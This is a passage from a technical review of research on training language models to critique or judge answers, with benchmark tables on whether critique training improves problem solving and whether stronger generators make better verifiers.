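| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |

These are again averages over six mathematics benchmarks, but this time the researchers chose checkpoints using problems outside the test set. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also quote another group's more careful evaluation of the model before training, in which it scored 32.2. Using that score as the baseline reduces the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. The gain on Llama was 4.2 points.

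Training on one problem about wind pressure cannot teach a model much olympiad mathematics, so the students did not absorb a body of knowledge from their teachers. This weakens one form of the distillation objection but strengthens another explanation, that training mostly draws out what the model had already learned. Wang, Nie and colleagues describe the method as unleashing latent ability. Qwen models are unusually easy to improve in this way, and reinforcement learning can improve them even when the rewards are random.

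The teachers were also told to provide the correct solution whenever the student's was wrong, so the objection may still partly hold. SFT used the same teachers, but all 600 of its examples began with the same question, whereas the CFT examples contained 100 different attempts. That variety helped, since the average after CFT was only 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model, when all 100 attempts came from a single model.

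The paper's printed example of a training critique is wrong. It approves a solution that takes the cube root of 2,048 to be 12, and claims to confirm that a wind speed of 12 miles per hour gives the required pressure of 32 pounds. But 12³ is 1,728, and the pressure at that speed would be 27 pounds. One bad example is little evidence about the other 599, but it is hard to see how a model could learn to locate errors from this one.

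Wang, Nie and colleagues also tried three logic tasks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on critiques of one time arithmetic problem raised average accuracy from 10.5% to 26.4%, compared with 13.4% for SFT on the same problem. Accuracy on DisambiguationQA rose from 5.0% to 28.3%, more than the 24.2% the model reached after training on a DisambiguationQA problem. Because training on a different task worked as well, the model probably learned a general habit, such as reasoning more carefully or stating its answer in the expected form. Song and colleagues found that some models improved in their first round of training because they learned to put their answers in the expected form.

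### Llama and reasoning models

CFT did badly in the most thorough test on a Llama model, by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues. They used Llama-3.3-70B to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100,000 WebInstruct questions. Before fine-tuning, the student averaged 41.3 on five mathematics benchmarks. CFT on the teacher's critiques left it at 41.5, while SFT on the teacher's answers raised it to 43.7. CFT on the original GPT-4o critiques gave 43.5, so the choice of teacher mattered about as much as the choice between critiques and answers. On three benchmarks of more general reasoning, CFT was half a point ahead of SFT.

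As a side effect, training on the GPT-4o critiques lowered the student's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 76.9% to 55.6%. SFT on the teacher's answers did not cause a similar drop. Wang and colleagues had reported a small improvement on the same test, but they started from a base model that followed instructions poorly, so its score had little room to fall.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and trained in much smaller batches, so their result is not a clean refutation. Their settings imply that the Llama student went through about 1,560 weight updates on their critiques, compared with about 100 in the original experiment. CFT was also sensitive to the learning rate in their tests, where a fivefold increase cut its average from 39.3 to 30.1. When they tested the published Qwen model, it averaged 48.9 on five benchmarks, close to the 50.2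 that Wang and colleagues had reported. The Qwen scores seem sound, but it is unclear how far they generalise.

In the rival method, the student receives a question, its own answer and the teacher's critique, and learns to write the teacher's corrected answer. In the test it receives only the question. This training raised the Llama student's score to 46.9. In a smaller run, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the critiques. Accuracy on AMC 2023 was 31.7% with relevant critiques, 26.7% with one generic sentence and 18.3% with critiques of unrelated problems. The content of a critique can therefore matter, which supports the first premise. But these students never learned to write critiques, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require practice in criticising.

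Critique fine-tuning can also fail on models that already reason at length. Wang, Nie and colleagues mention mixed results on strong reasoning models. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the original GPT-4o critiques lowered its AIME 2024 score from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the critiques being short, since the model normally writes long chains of reasoning.

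They then had the model write long critiques of its own answers and kept the critiques that were correct according to an answer key. The control was SFT on the same number of the model's own correct answers. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Untrained | SFT on own answers | CFT on own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
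| 1.5 billion | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

In mathematics, this is the best reply to the distillation objection, because no stronger model wrote any of the text. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% whether it was trained on its own critiques or on those of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, compared with 57.9% after SFT on its own answers. The effects are small, however. Each model answered the 30 questions 16 times, so a lead of 2.3 points is 11 answers out of 480. The critique data may also contain harder problems, because it includes corrected solutions to problems that the model first got wrong, while the SFT data contains only problems that it solved directly.

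Wang, Song and colleagues also measured critique separately. They used another model's answers to the 30 AIME questions. That model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had answered 7 correctly. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model criticised and corrected these answers, 6 were right. After it was trained on its own critiques, 10 were right. Training made it a better critic, but the trained model gets about 18 of the 30 right when it solves the questions from scratch. Reading the other model's mistaken solutions seems to have made its answers worse.

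### Shopping and customer service

The strongest evidence for CFT now comes from outside both mathematics and the Qwen family. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves airline and retail customers under a written company policy. In WebShop, it must find and buy a suitable product in a simulated shop. *Critique-Coder* (2025) extends critique training to programming, but through reinforcement learning.

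The researchers had each student model attempt the training tasks. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed every action and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The students trained on the correction alone, the critique alone or both, always with the mistake left in the context. The students received no critiques in the final tests. The figures are the percentage of new tasks completed.

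| Task | Student | Untrained | Correction only | Critique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
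| WebShop | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

This comparison is close to the control that the original experiment lacked. The same teacher responded to the same mistakes, and the students differed only in which part of the teacher's output they learned to write. Training on critiques beat training on corrections in all eight cases, by an average of 5.0 points, or 3.1 without the unusually large lead for Nemotron on WebShop. A critique can describe the right action in words, so the critique-only students were not entirely without corrections. They may also have learned more from the rule or missing information that a critique names than from any practice in judging.

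On τ²-Bench, imitating the teacher's own complete runs beat training on critiques and corrections together for two of the three smaller students. On WebShop, imitation led to success rates of only 15% to 19%, because the students tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything.

When Gemma 4 31B was both teacher and student, it improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop after training on its own critiques and corrections. As the teacher, however, it could see information hidden from the student, including the reference actions and the marking criteria. When Zeng and colleagues removed this information in a τ²-Bench test with the three smaller students, their success rates fell by 7.5 points on average but stayed above those of the untrained models. They did not repeat this test with Gemma 4 31B as its own teacher, so it is unknown whether that model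 could improve from its own critiques without the hidden information.

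## Reinforcement learning on verdicts, and what transfers in each direction

Some of the gains from critique fine-tuning may come from the mathematics in a stronger teacher's critiques. In reinforcement learning on verdicts, the model writes its own assessment of an answer, and a program rewards it only if the final verdict is right. If the model then solves more problems, the improvement cannot come from imitating a teacher's critiques.

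A fair control is also easy to arrange. A second copy of the model trains on the same questions, with the same reference answers and algorithm, but is rewarded for answering correctly. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues compared this answer training with verdict training and measured both judging and answering afterwards.

### One training step

Chen and colleagues used three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Each step of verdict training has four parts.

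1. The model answers 128 questions eight times each, which gives 1,024 answers.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The program discards malformed and very long answers, along with any question that the model got wrong every time. From the rest it picks 128 answers to a wide range of questions, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges each of the 128 answers eight times, and the program rewards the verdicts that match the labels.

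The balancing in the third part matters because most answers are wrong early in training and most are right later. Without it, a model could get most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model that always gives the same verdict gets only half the reward.

Suppose the model judges the faulty solution to the quadratic equation from the first section, and three of its eight verdicts are "incorrect". Under GRPO, those three outputs each score about +1.3 and the other five about −0.8. Training then makes the three outputs more probable, including any algebra before the verdict. The model may have checked the sum of the roots, or it may have solved the equation again and compared the results, in which case verdict training is partly practice in solving equations.

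Answer training needs only the first two parts, so verdict training produces about two outputs for every one in answer training. Running both for 1,000 steps therefore does not guarantee that they use equal computing power. Verdict training's outputs may be much shorter, which would offset some or all of the difference.

### From verdicts to answers

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks and tried three ways of combining the two rewards. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all six benchmarks and the percentage for the 2025 AIME alone.

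| Training | Average, 1.5B | Average, 3B | Average, 7B | AIME 2025, 1.5B | AIME 2025, 3B | AIME 2025, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| Verdicts, then answers | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 17.7 |

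On average, models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to answer, and they wrote shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model used 1,152 tokens per solution after verdict training and 4,458 after answer training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-timed checking, which avoids needless rechecking. Answer training may also have made solutions longer, which the comparison cannot rule out because it does not include the untrained models' lengths.

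To test whether the models had become better at noticing mistakes, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each model to continue them. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained and answer-trained models. This supports the idea that practice in judging helps a model check its own work while solving, which is more specific than the claim that such practice raises benchmark scores.

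The comparison also leaves out the untrained models' accuracy. Chen and colleagues report untrained answering scores only for the smallest model, in a separate majority-vote test, where the most common of many answers is scored. The average across four of the benchmarks was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after a thousand steps of answer training and 25.1% after verdict training. Majority voting can hide progress, because a model that becomes more consistent may still give the same most common answer. But if answer training achieved little, verdict training could outscore it without helping much. For the two larger models, the published averages show that the two methods ended up roughly level, but not how much either helped.

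Alternating worked best of the combinations. The model trained on answers for a number of steps, then on verdicts about the answers it had just produced, and repeated the cycle. This beat answer training at every size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but did no better than verdict training alone at 3 billion parameters. Applying both rewards in every step gave a smaller gain at 1.5 billion parameters, none at 3 billion and a loss at 7 billion. Chen and colleagues write that their integrated strategies consistently outperform answer training, but the largest model scored 0.2 points lower than with answer training when it started with verdicts.

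On AIME 2025, answer training alone gave the best score for both larger models. For the largest model, the gap between 18.1% and 11.7% is about 31 answers out of 480. These questions are newer than the models, so they are more informative than the older benchmarks.

### From answers to verdicts

To test the other direction, Chen and colleagues had the same models judge a fixed set of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

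| Model | Untrained | Answer training | Verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 (+0.37) | 62.31 (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 (−4.63) | 65.69 (+5.87) |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 (+4.38) | 69.50 (+5.04) |

The first two rows fit Chen and colleagues' claim that better answering does not bring a corresponding gain in verification. So does their finding that the smallest model became no better at judging its own answers during answer training. The 7-billion-parameter model, the largest of the three, does not fit, because answer training gave it 87% of the improvement that verdict training did. The three changes average almost exactly zero because one model's clear loss offsets another's small gain and the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement.

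Three models are too few to establish that reverse transfer appears as models get larger. The researchers also did not report true positive and true negative rates, which weakens the measure. The smallest model scored 45.58% before training, worse than a coin flip, so it may have leaned heavily towards one verdict or often failed to give one. A change in either tendency could raise or lower any of these scores without changing how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones.

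### Judging pairs of answers about images

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found transfer in models that handle images. They started with about 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question, two responses and a label marking the better response or a tie. The labels came from people or from GPT models. The researchers removed GPT's reasons from the examples so that the model would have to find its own. Correct preferences earned 90% of the reward, and the other 10% came from reasoning inside the prescribed tags and putting the verdict in a box.

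Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way raised its average on 24 benchmarks from 54.28 to 57.38, a gain of 3.1 points. The 5.7% gain reported in the abstract is relative to the starting score. Two of the 24 benchmarks test judging, but the gain is about the same without them. The next table separates these two from the 22 answering benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|
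| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Format reward only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Preferences only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Answers only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Preferences and answers mixed | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Preferences, then answers | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answers, then preferences | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Preference training improved answering almost as much as answer training did, with 40,000 examples instead of 70,000. In the other direction, answer training made the model a worse judge. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested three other published models that developers had trained to answer, starting from the same base model. As judges, all three averaged below the base model, scoring 59.8, 53.9 and 32.3, although the best beat it on one of the two benchmarks. Guessing between two responses should give about 50%, so the model that scored 32.3 probably often failed to return a usable verdict. That would mean it had become less flexible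 in following a new kind of instruction, but not necessarily worse at recognising good answers.

Mixing the two kinds of data gave a worse generator than either kind alone, as it had for the largest of the three mathematics models. But the best order was the opposite of the one Chen and colleagues tried. Answer training followed by preference training gave the highest answering score. In the reverse order, answer training undid about three quarters of the gain in judging. The skill trained last seems to have been better preserved.

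Judging and answering improved together only for the first 200 steps of preference training. Answering peaked around step 350 and then began to fall, while the judging score fluctuated. Choosing the best judge would therefore not necessarily give a developer the best generator.

When Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate GPT's written reasons for the same 40,000 preferences, its overall average fell slightly, to 53.56. In this experiment, the model gained more from finding its own reasons for a bare label than from copying a teacher's, which contradicts the simplest version of the distillation objection.

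The format-only run tests another explanation, that the gain comes from learning to reason before answering. The model was rewarded only for doing that, not for choosing the right preference, and this produced 0.6 of the 3.0 points gained in answering. Format training accounted for about half the gain in reasoning about images (from 42.1 to 43.9, compared with 45.8 after preference training) and nearly half in reasoning about video. But on general questions about what an image shows, it lowered the score from 58.6 to 57.4, while preference training raised it to 60.7. This pattern is what one would expect if, as Wang, Li and colleagues suggest, choosing the response that fits the image makes the model look more carefully.

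### Code

Labels for programs do not require a reference answer, because a computer can run each program against tests. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to write programs, and converted part of the training data into verdict tasks. In these tasks, the model received a problem and a finished program, wrote a critique, and was rewarded if its final verdict was right.

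A larger Qwen model wrote the programs for judging, but it was weaker than the 4-billion-parameter student, solving 32.2% of the problems on the first attempt compared with the student's 43.7%. To allow for correct programs that ran out of time, the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so some faulty programs were probably labelled correct.

They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of verdict tasks for the smaller model. The scores are averages over five programming benchmarks.

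| Share of verdict tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

After training on verdict tasks alone, the model scored slightly lower than before. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that verdict training is enough to improve generation, and unlike the mathematics experiment, it includes an untrained baseline. The loss was concentrated in the harder part of BigCodeBench, where the score fell from 20.9 to 17.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, verdict training alone raised the score from 54.2 to 56.6, as much as answer training did. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to judge drifts away from writing complete programs.

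Replacing a fifth of the answer data with verdict tasks did help, raising the smaller model's average by 1.5 points and the larger one's by 1.7. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench to choose which checkpoint to keep, but the smaller model still gained 1.2 points on the other four benchmarks. On four kinds of logic puzzle absent from the training data, the mixture scored 52.8, compared with 48.8 for answer training and 46.7 for the untrained model. Verdict tasks therefore seem to teach something that answer training misses, though they are a poor substitute for it.

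The resulting model's verdicts did not help it choose among its own programs. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each one 64 times, but picking the solution with the most approvals brought no improvement. The image model, by contrast, raised its average on five benchmarks from 54.9 to 64.0 by choosing among 128 of its own responses, compared with 59.4 when the untrained model chose. Ruan and colleagues argue that verdict training helps while a model is still reasoning and that the benefit disappears when only the finished program is visible. That would explain their result but not the image model's improvement.

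Other work on critics for code cannot show whether training in critique and training in generation reinforce each other, because the critic and the generator do not share the weights being trained. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic is a separate model that helps a generator revise its programs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic and a coder built on the same frozen model, each with its own small set of added weights.

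### Labels, latent ability and random rewards

Training without the teacher's text still uses outside information. In the mathematics experiment, each verdict label comes from comparing an answer with the reference, so verdict training and answer training learn from the same reference answers. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again is rewarded mainly when it solves the problem correctly. This reward is noisier than in answer training, because a model that gets its own solution wrong will often still be right to reject the answer it is checking. But over many examples, both rewards favour correct solving.

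The experiment can therefore show that rewarding verdicts improves answers, but not that criticism itself is responsible. A better test would use problems whose answers can be checked quickly by a method unrelated to solving them, such as factorisation, and measure whether learning the check also helps the model find the factors. The test with inserted errors comes closest to this, though a model could also pass it by ignoring the faulty steps and solving the problem from scratch.

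A more serious problem is that some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | +27.1 |
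| Agreement with a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random, by coin flip | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required box | +13.8 |

If rewards assigned by coin flip can produce almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, two informative rewards could easily give similar results without any transfer between skills, because both might only draw out what the model had already learned. That would also explain the near-tie between verdict training and answer training, which looks like the strongest evidence for transfer.

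Shao, Li and colleagues trace much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of them, although it could not run it, and the solutions with code were right far more often than the rest. Training on any of these rewards raised the share to around 90% or higher, at least at first. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

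Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the coin-flip result to a detail of the GRPO algorithm, which typically stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by about a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards would otherwise cancel out on average, but the limit makes them favour whatever the model is already likely to write. When the researchers removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

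Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, arguing that Qwen2.5's pre-training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in that data, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of the limit under random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the outputs are. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists a third explanation, that strong models improve in this way whatever their family. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

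A large boost from random rewards is less likely in Chen and colleagues' experiment on verdicts. They used Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which had already had further training after pre-training, rather than the Math base models that responded so strongly to noise. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues also raised the upper limit in GRPO, which should weaken the bias towards likely tokens. However, the same facts suggest that these models had less to gain from any training, which makes the missing baselines more important.

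Memorised test problems may also have affected these results. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems and 33.7% of AMC problems word for word, but almost none from Minerva and none from AIME 2025. For the 7-billion-parameter model, verdict training scored higher than answer training on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%), level with it on Minerva and much lower on AIME 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation cannot fully explain this pattern, because verdict training also scored lower on AMC (59.7% against 65.3%), the test with the largest share of problems Qwen2.5-7B could complete. On the tests with the least sign of memorisation, verdict training was no better than answer training for the largest model, and it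 was clearly worse on new competition problems.

The gains in verdict accuracy are harder to dismiss, since a model does not usually become a better judge by recalling answers to test problems. The code results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that any reward improves performance, because verdict training alone failed there, while a mixture with the right proportions beat answer training on both models.

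*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families. Wang, Li and colleagues did so, and report that preference training significantly improved both answering and judging in MiMo-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. The Llama result is particularly useful because Llama models rarely benefited from random rewards in mathematics. But testing a different family is not a complete safeguard. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-flip rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

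A verdict task shows the model a problem and a worked solution at every step, so its prompts might have a similar effect. The obvious control is to keep those prompts and replace the labels with random ones. Chen, Ruan, Wang and their colleagues do not report running this control. Until someone does, it will be unclear how much of the improvement in answering comes from learning to judge correctly and how much comes from repeatedly reasoning about the solutions shown.

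## Whether a stronger generator is a better critic

People who expect generation to help critique usually reason that a model can judge an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results, so a model that solves more problems should judge more answers correctly. The training experiments gave this idea mixed support, since answer training clearly improved verdicts in only one of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested. But one round of training changes a model's skill only a little, so comparing models that differ widely in skill shows more clearly whether better generators are also better critics.

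The claim that a stronger generator is a better critic combines two questions. The first is whether a model judges a fixed set of answers more accurately as its own skill rises. The second is whether answers become easier or harder to check as the generator that writes them improves. When a model checks its own work, improving it changes both the judge and the answers, and these changes may have opposite effects on the accuracy of its verdicts.

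### What solving and comparing would achieve

Suppose a verifier always solves the problem first and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let s be the share of problems it solves. Let m be the chance that, when it fails on a problem that the generator also got wrong, both reach the same wrong answer. Then:

true positive rate = s

true negative rate = 1 − m(1 − s)

In open-ended mathematics, wrong answers can take many values, so m may be small. If m is zero, the verifier rejects every wrong answer, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones) is (1 + s)/2. A verifier that solves 60% of the problems would then score 80%.

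If verifiers worked this way, harder problems would make them reject more right answers but accept hardly any more wrong ones. The generator's skill would matter only if better generators made mistakes more like the verifier's own.

### Better solvers as verifiers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers. Their 12 benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The results measured each model's solving skill and, averaged over the models, each problem's difficulty. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible.

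Across all problems, better solvers gave more accurate verdicts. The correlation between solving skill and balanced accuracy was strongest, at above 0.9, on problems of medium difficulty, which the average model solved 40–50% of the time. On hard problems, which the average model solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%. In the other two subjects, it stayed flat regardless of the verifier's solving skill.

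A high correlation means the models lie close to a line, but the line may not be steep. Zhou and colleagues give approximate figures for a few verifiers in mathematics, which can be compared with the formula with m = 0.

| Average solve rate of the problems | Verifier | Share it solves | Balanced accuracy from the formula | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
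| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| 40–50% | A weaker model | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The weaker solvers' verdict accuracy is roughly what they would get by solving each problem themselves and comparing answers, but the better solvers' accuracy is well below what their skill should allow. On the medium problems, models that solved 80% were only about five points more accurate in their verdicts than models that solved 50%. The shortfall continues on the easiest problems, where the verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B differed by about ten points even though both solved nearly all of them.

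The part of the argument about right answers is better supported. As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more right answers, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. In one case, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly calculated a 1/3 chance that two bags of coloured balls would end up with the same contents. GPT-4o rejected this answer because it had calculated 1/5, even though its own explanation counted two favourable balls out of six.

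To see how common such cases were, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes in the solutions that GPT-4o worked out while judging. On hard problems, it found one in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections. That makes failed solving a major cause of wrong rejections, but GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in most of them.

Solving and comparing can do worse than guessing when there are few answers to choose from. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because its own choice matches them half the time. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why verifiers scored below chance on hard questions about short texts, since some of those questions had only three options.

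None of this shows that teaching a model to solve more problems would make it a better verifier. The models that solve more are often larger, newer and trained on more data, and any of these differences could improve their verdicts directly.

### Harder mistakes from better generators

The evidence is clearer on the second question: wrong answers from stronger generators are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and varied the generator, using only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Rejection rates fell similarly for nearly all verifiers in all three subjects. Right answers from better generators were slightly easier to recognise, but most verifiers already accepted the great majority of right answers, which left little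 room for improvement.

Weak generators often make mistakes that a verifier can spot without solving the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen numbers from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A verifier only has to notice the contradiction to reject this solution. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing answers, and found fewer of these problems in the wrong solutions of stronger generators. When a stronger model is wrong, it is more likely to have overlooked a case early on and then reasoned correctly from there.

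If the verifier always solved the problem itself and compared answers, the tidiness of a wrong solution would not affect its verdict. To accept 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, it would have to reach the same wrong answer at least 83% of the time. The two models may share some mistakes because they come from the same family, but that much agreement seems unlikely. More probably, the verifier often follows the solution it is given. Telling it to solve the problem first did not remove the decline, so it may also abandon its own answer when a fluent solution disagrees.

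Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. If a key is wrong, a strong generator's right answer counts as a mistake, and so does the verifier's decision to accept it. Problems with wrong keys are also likely to pass the filter, because every generator will sometimes seem to fail on them. Such problems could account for some of the drop from 68% to 17%, though Zhou and colleagues used several checks to avoid marking right answers wrong.

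The consequences for a user can be large. In the following example, the two true negative rates come from Zhou and colleagues, and the accuracies and true positive rates are invented.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented) | 40% | 70% |
| True positive rate (invented) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True negative rate (measured) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 100 written | 36 | 66.5 |
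| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 written | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 65% | 73% |
| Verifier gain | 25 points | 3 points |

The stronger generator makes half as many mistakes, but a larger share of them gets past the verifier. Its accepted answers are still more reliable because it writes so many more right ones. The gain from verification is smaller for the stronger generator, only partly because there are fewer mistakes to remove. If the verifier had still rejected 68% of the wrong answers, that gain would have been 17 points instead of 3.

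Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2 27B outscored Gemma-2 9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. Across a whole subject, filtering closed 30–50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

With the strongest generators, using GPT-4o as the verifier helped little more than using Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker verifier, and neither raised accuracy by more than about ten points.

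A stronger generator's mistakes are not always harder to find. In the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, verifiers most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more proofs that were fully correct.

### Solvers that judge badly

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 15 datasets and found a roughly linear relationship between how well they answered questions and how well they judged answers. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was a clear exception and an early example of a model that solves problems well but judges answers poorly. The judging score below is F1, which is high only if a model flags most wrong answers and is usually right when it flags one. Random guessing scores 50.8.

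| Model | Answering accuracy (%) | Judging, with worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4 | 32.5 |

Phi-2 answered more questions correctly than the two larger models but was worse than both at judging answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on textbook-style material and exercises taught it to reason but gave it little practice in criticism. A score below chance can also mean that a model seldom rejects anything. With one prompt, Vicuna-13B, one of the other models, flagged under 5% of the answers as wrong, although more than half were.

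The choice of prompt reversed part of the ranking. When the models had to give a bare verdict without examples, Phi-2 scored 39.0 and Vicuna-33B scored 24.0. This case shows that answering skill does not guarantee good verdicts, but we can infer little from it about how well either model could judge under the best conditions.

A model can also recognise a valid answer that it almost never produces. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models could tell valid candidates from invalid ones in a biology task, even though their own answers were almost never valid. The task was about reading frames, which are ways of dividing a genetic sequence into groups of three letters. Some conditions in this task are quick to check, while others require a longer scan of the sequence. In problems about networks of electrical resistors, by contrast, models that failed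 to reconstruct the network also made systematic errors when checking. Solving skill seems to matter most when checking requires much of the same work as solving.

### A right verdict and a good critique

Most of these measurements count only verdicts. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked human evaluators to rate the critiques behind the verdicts in CriticBench. The figures are percentages of all cases.

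| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3 | 14.6 |
| Poor critique | 26.0 | 4.1 |

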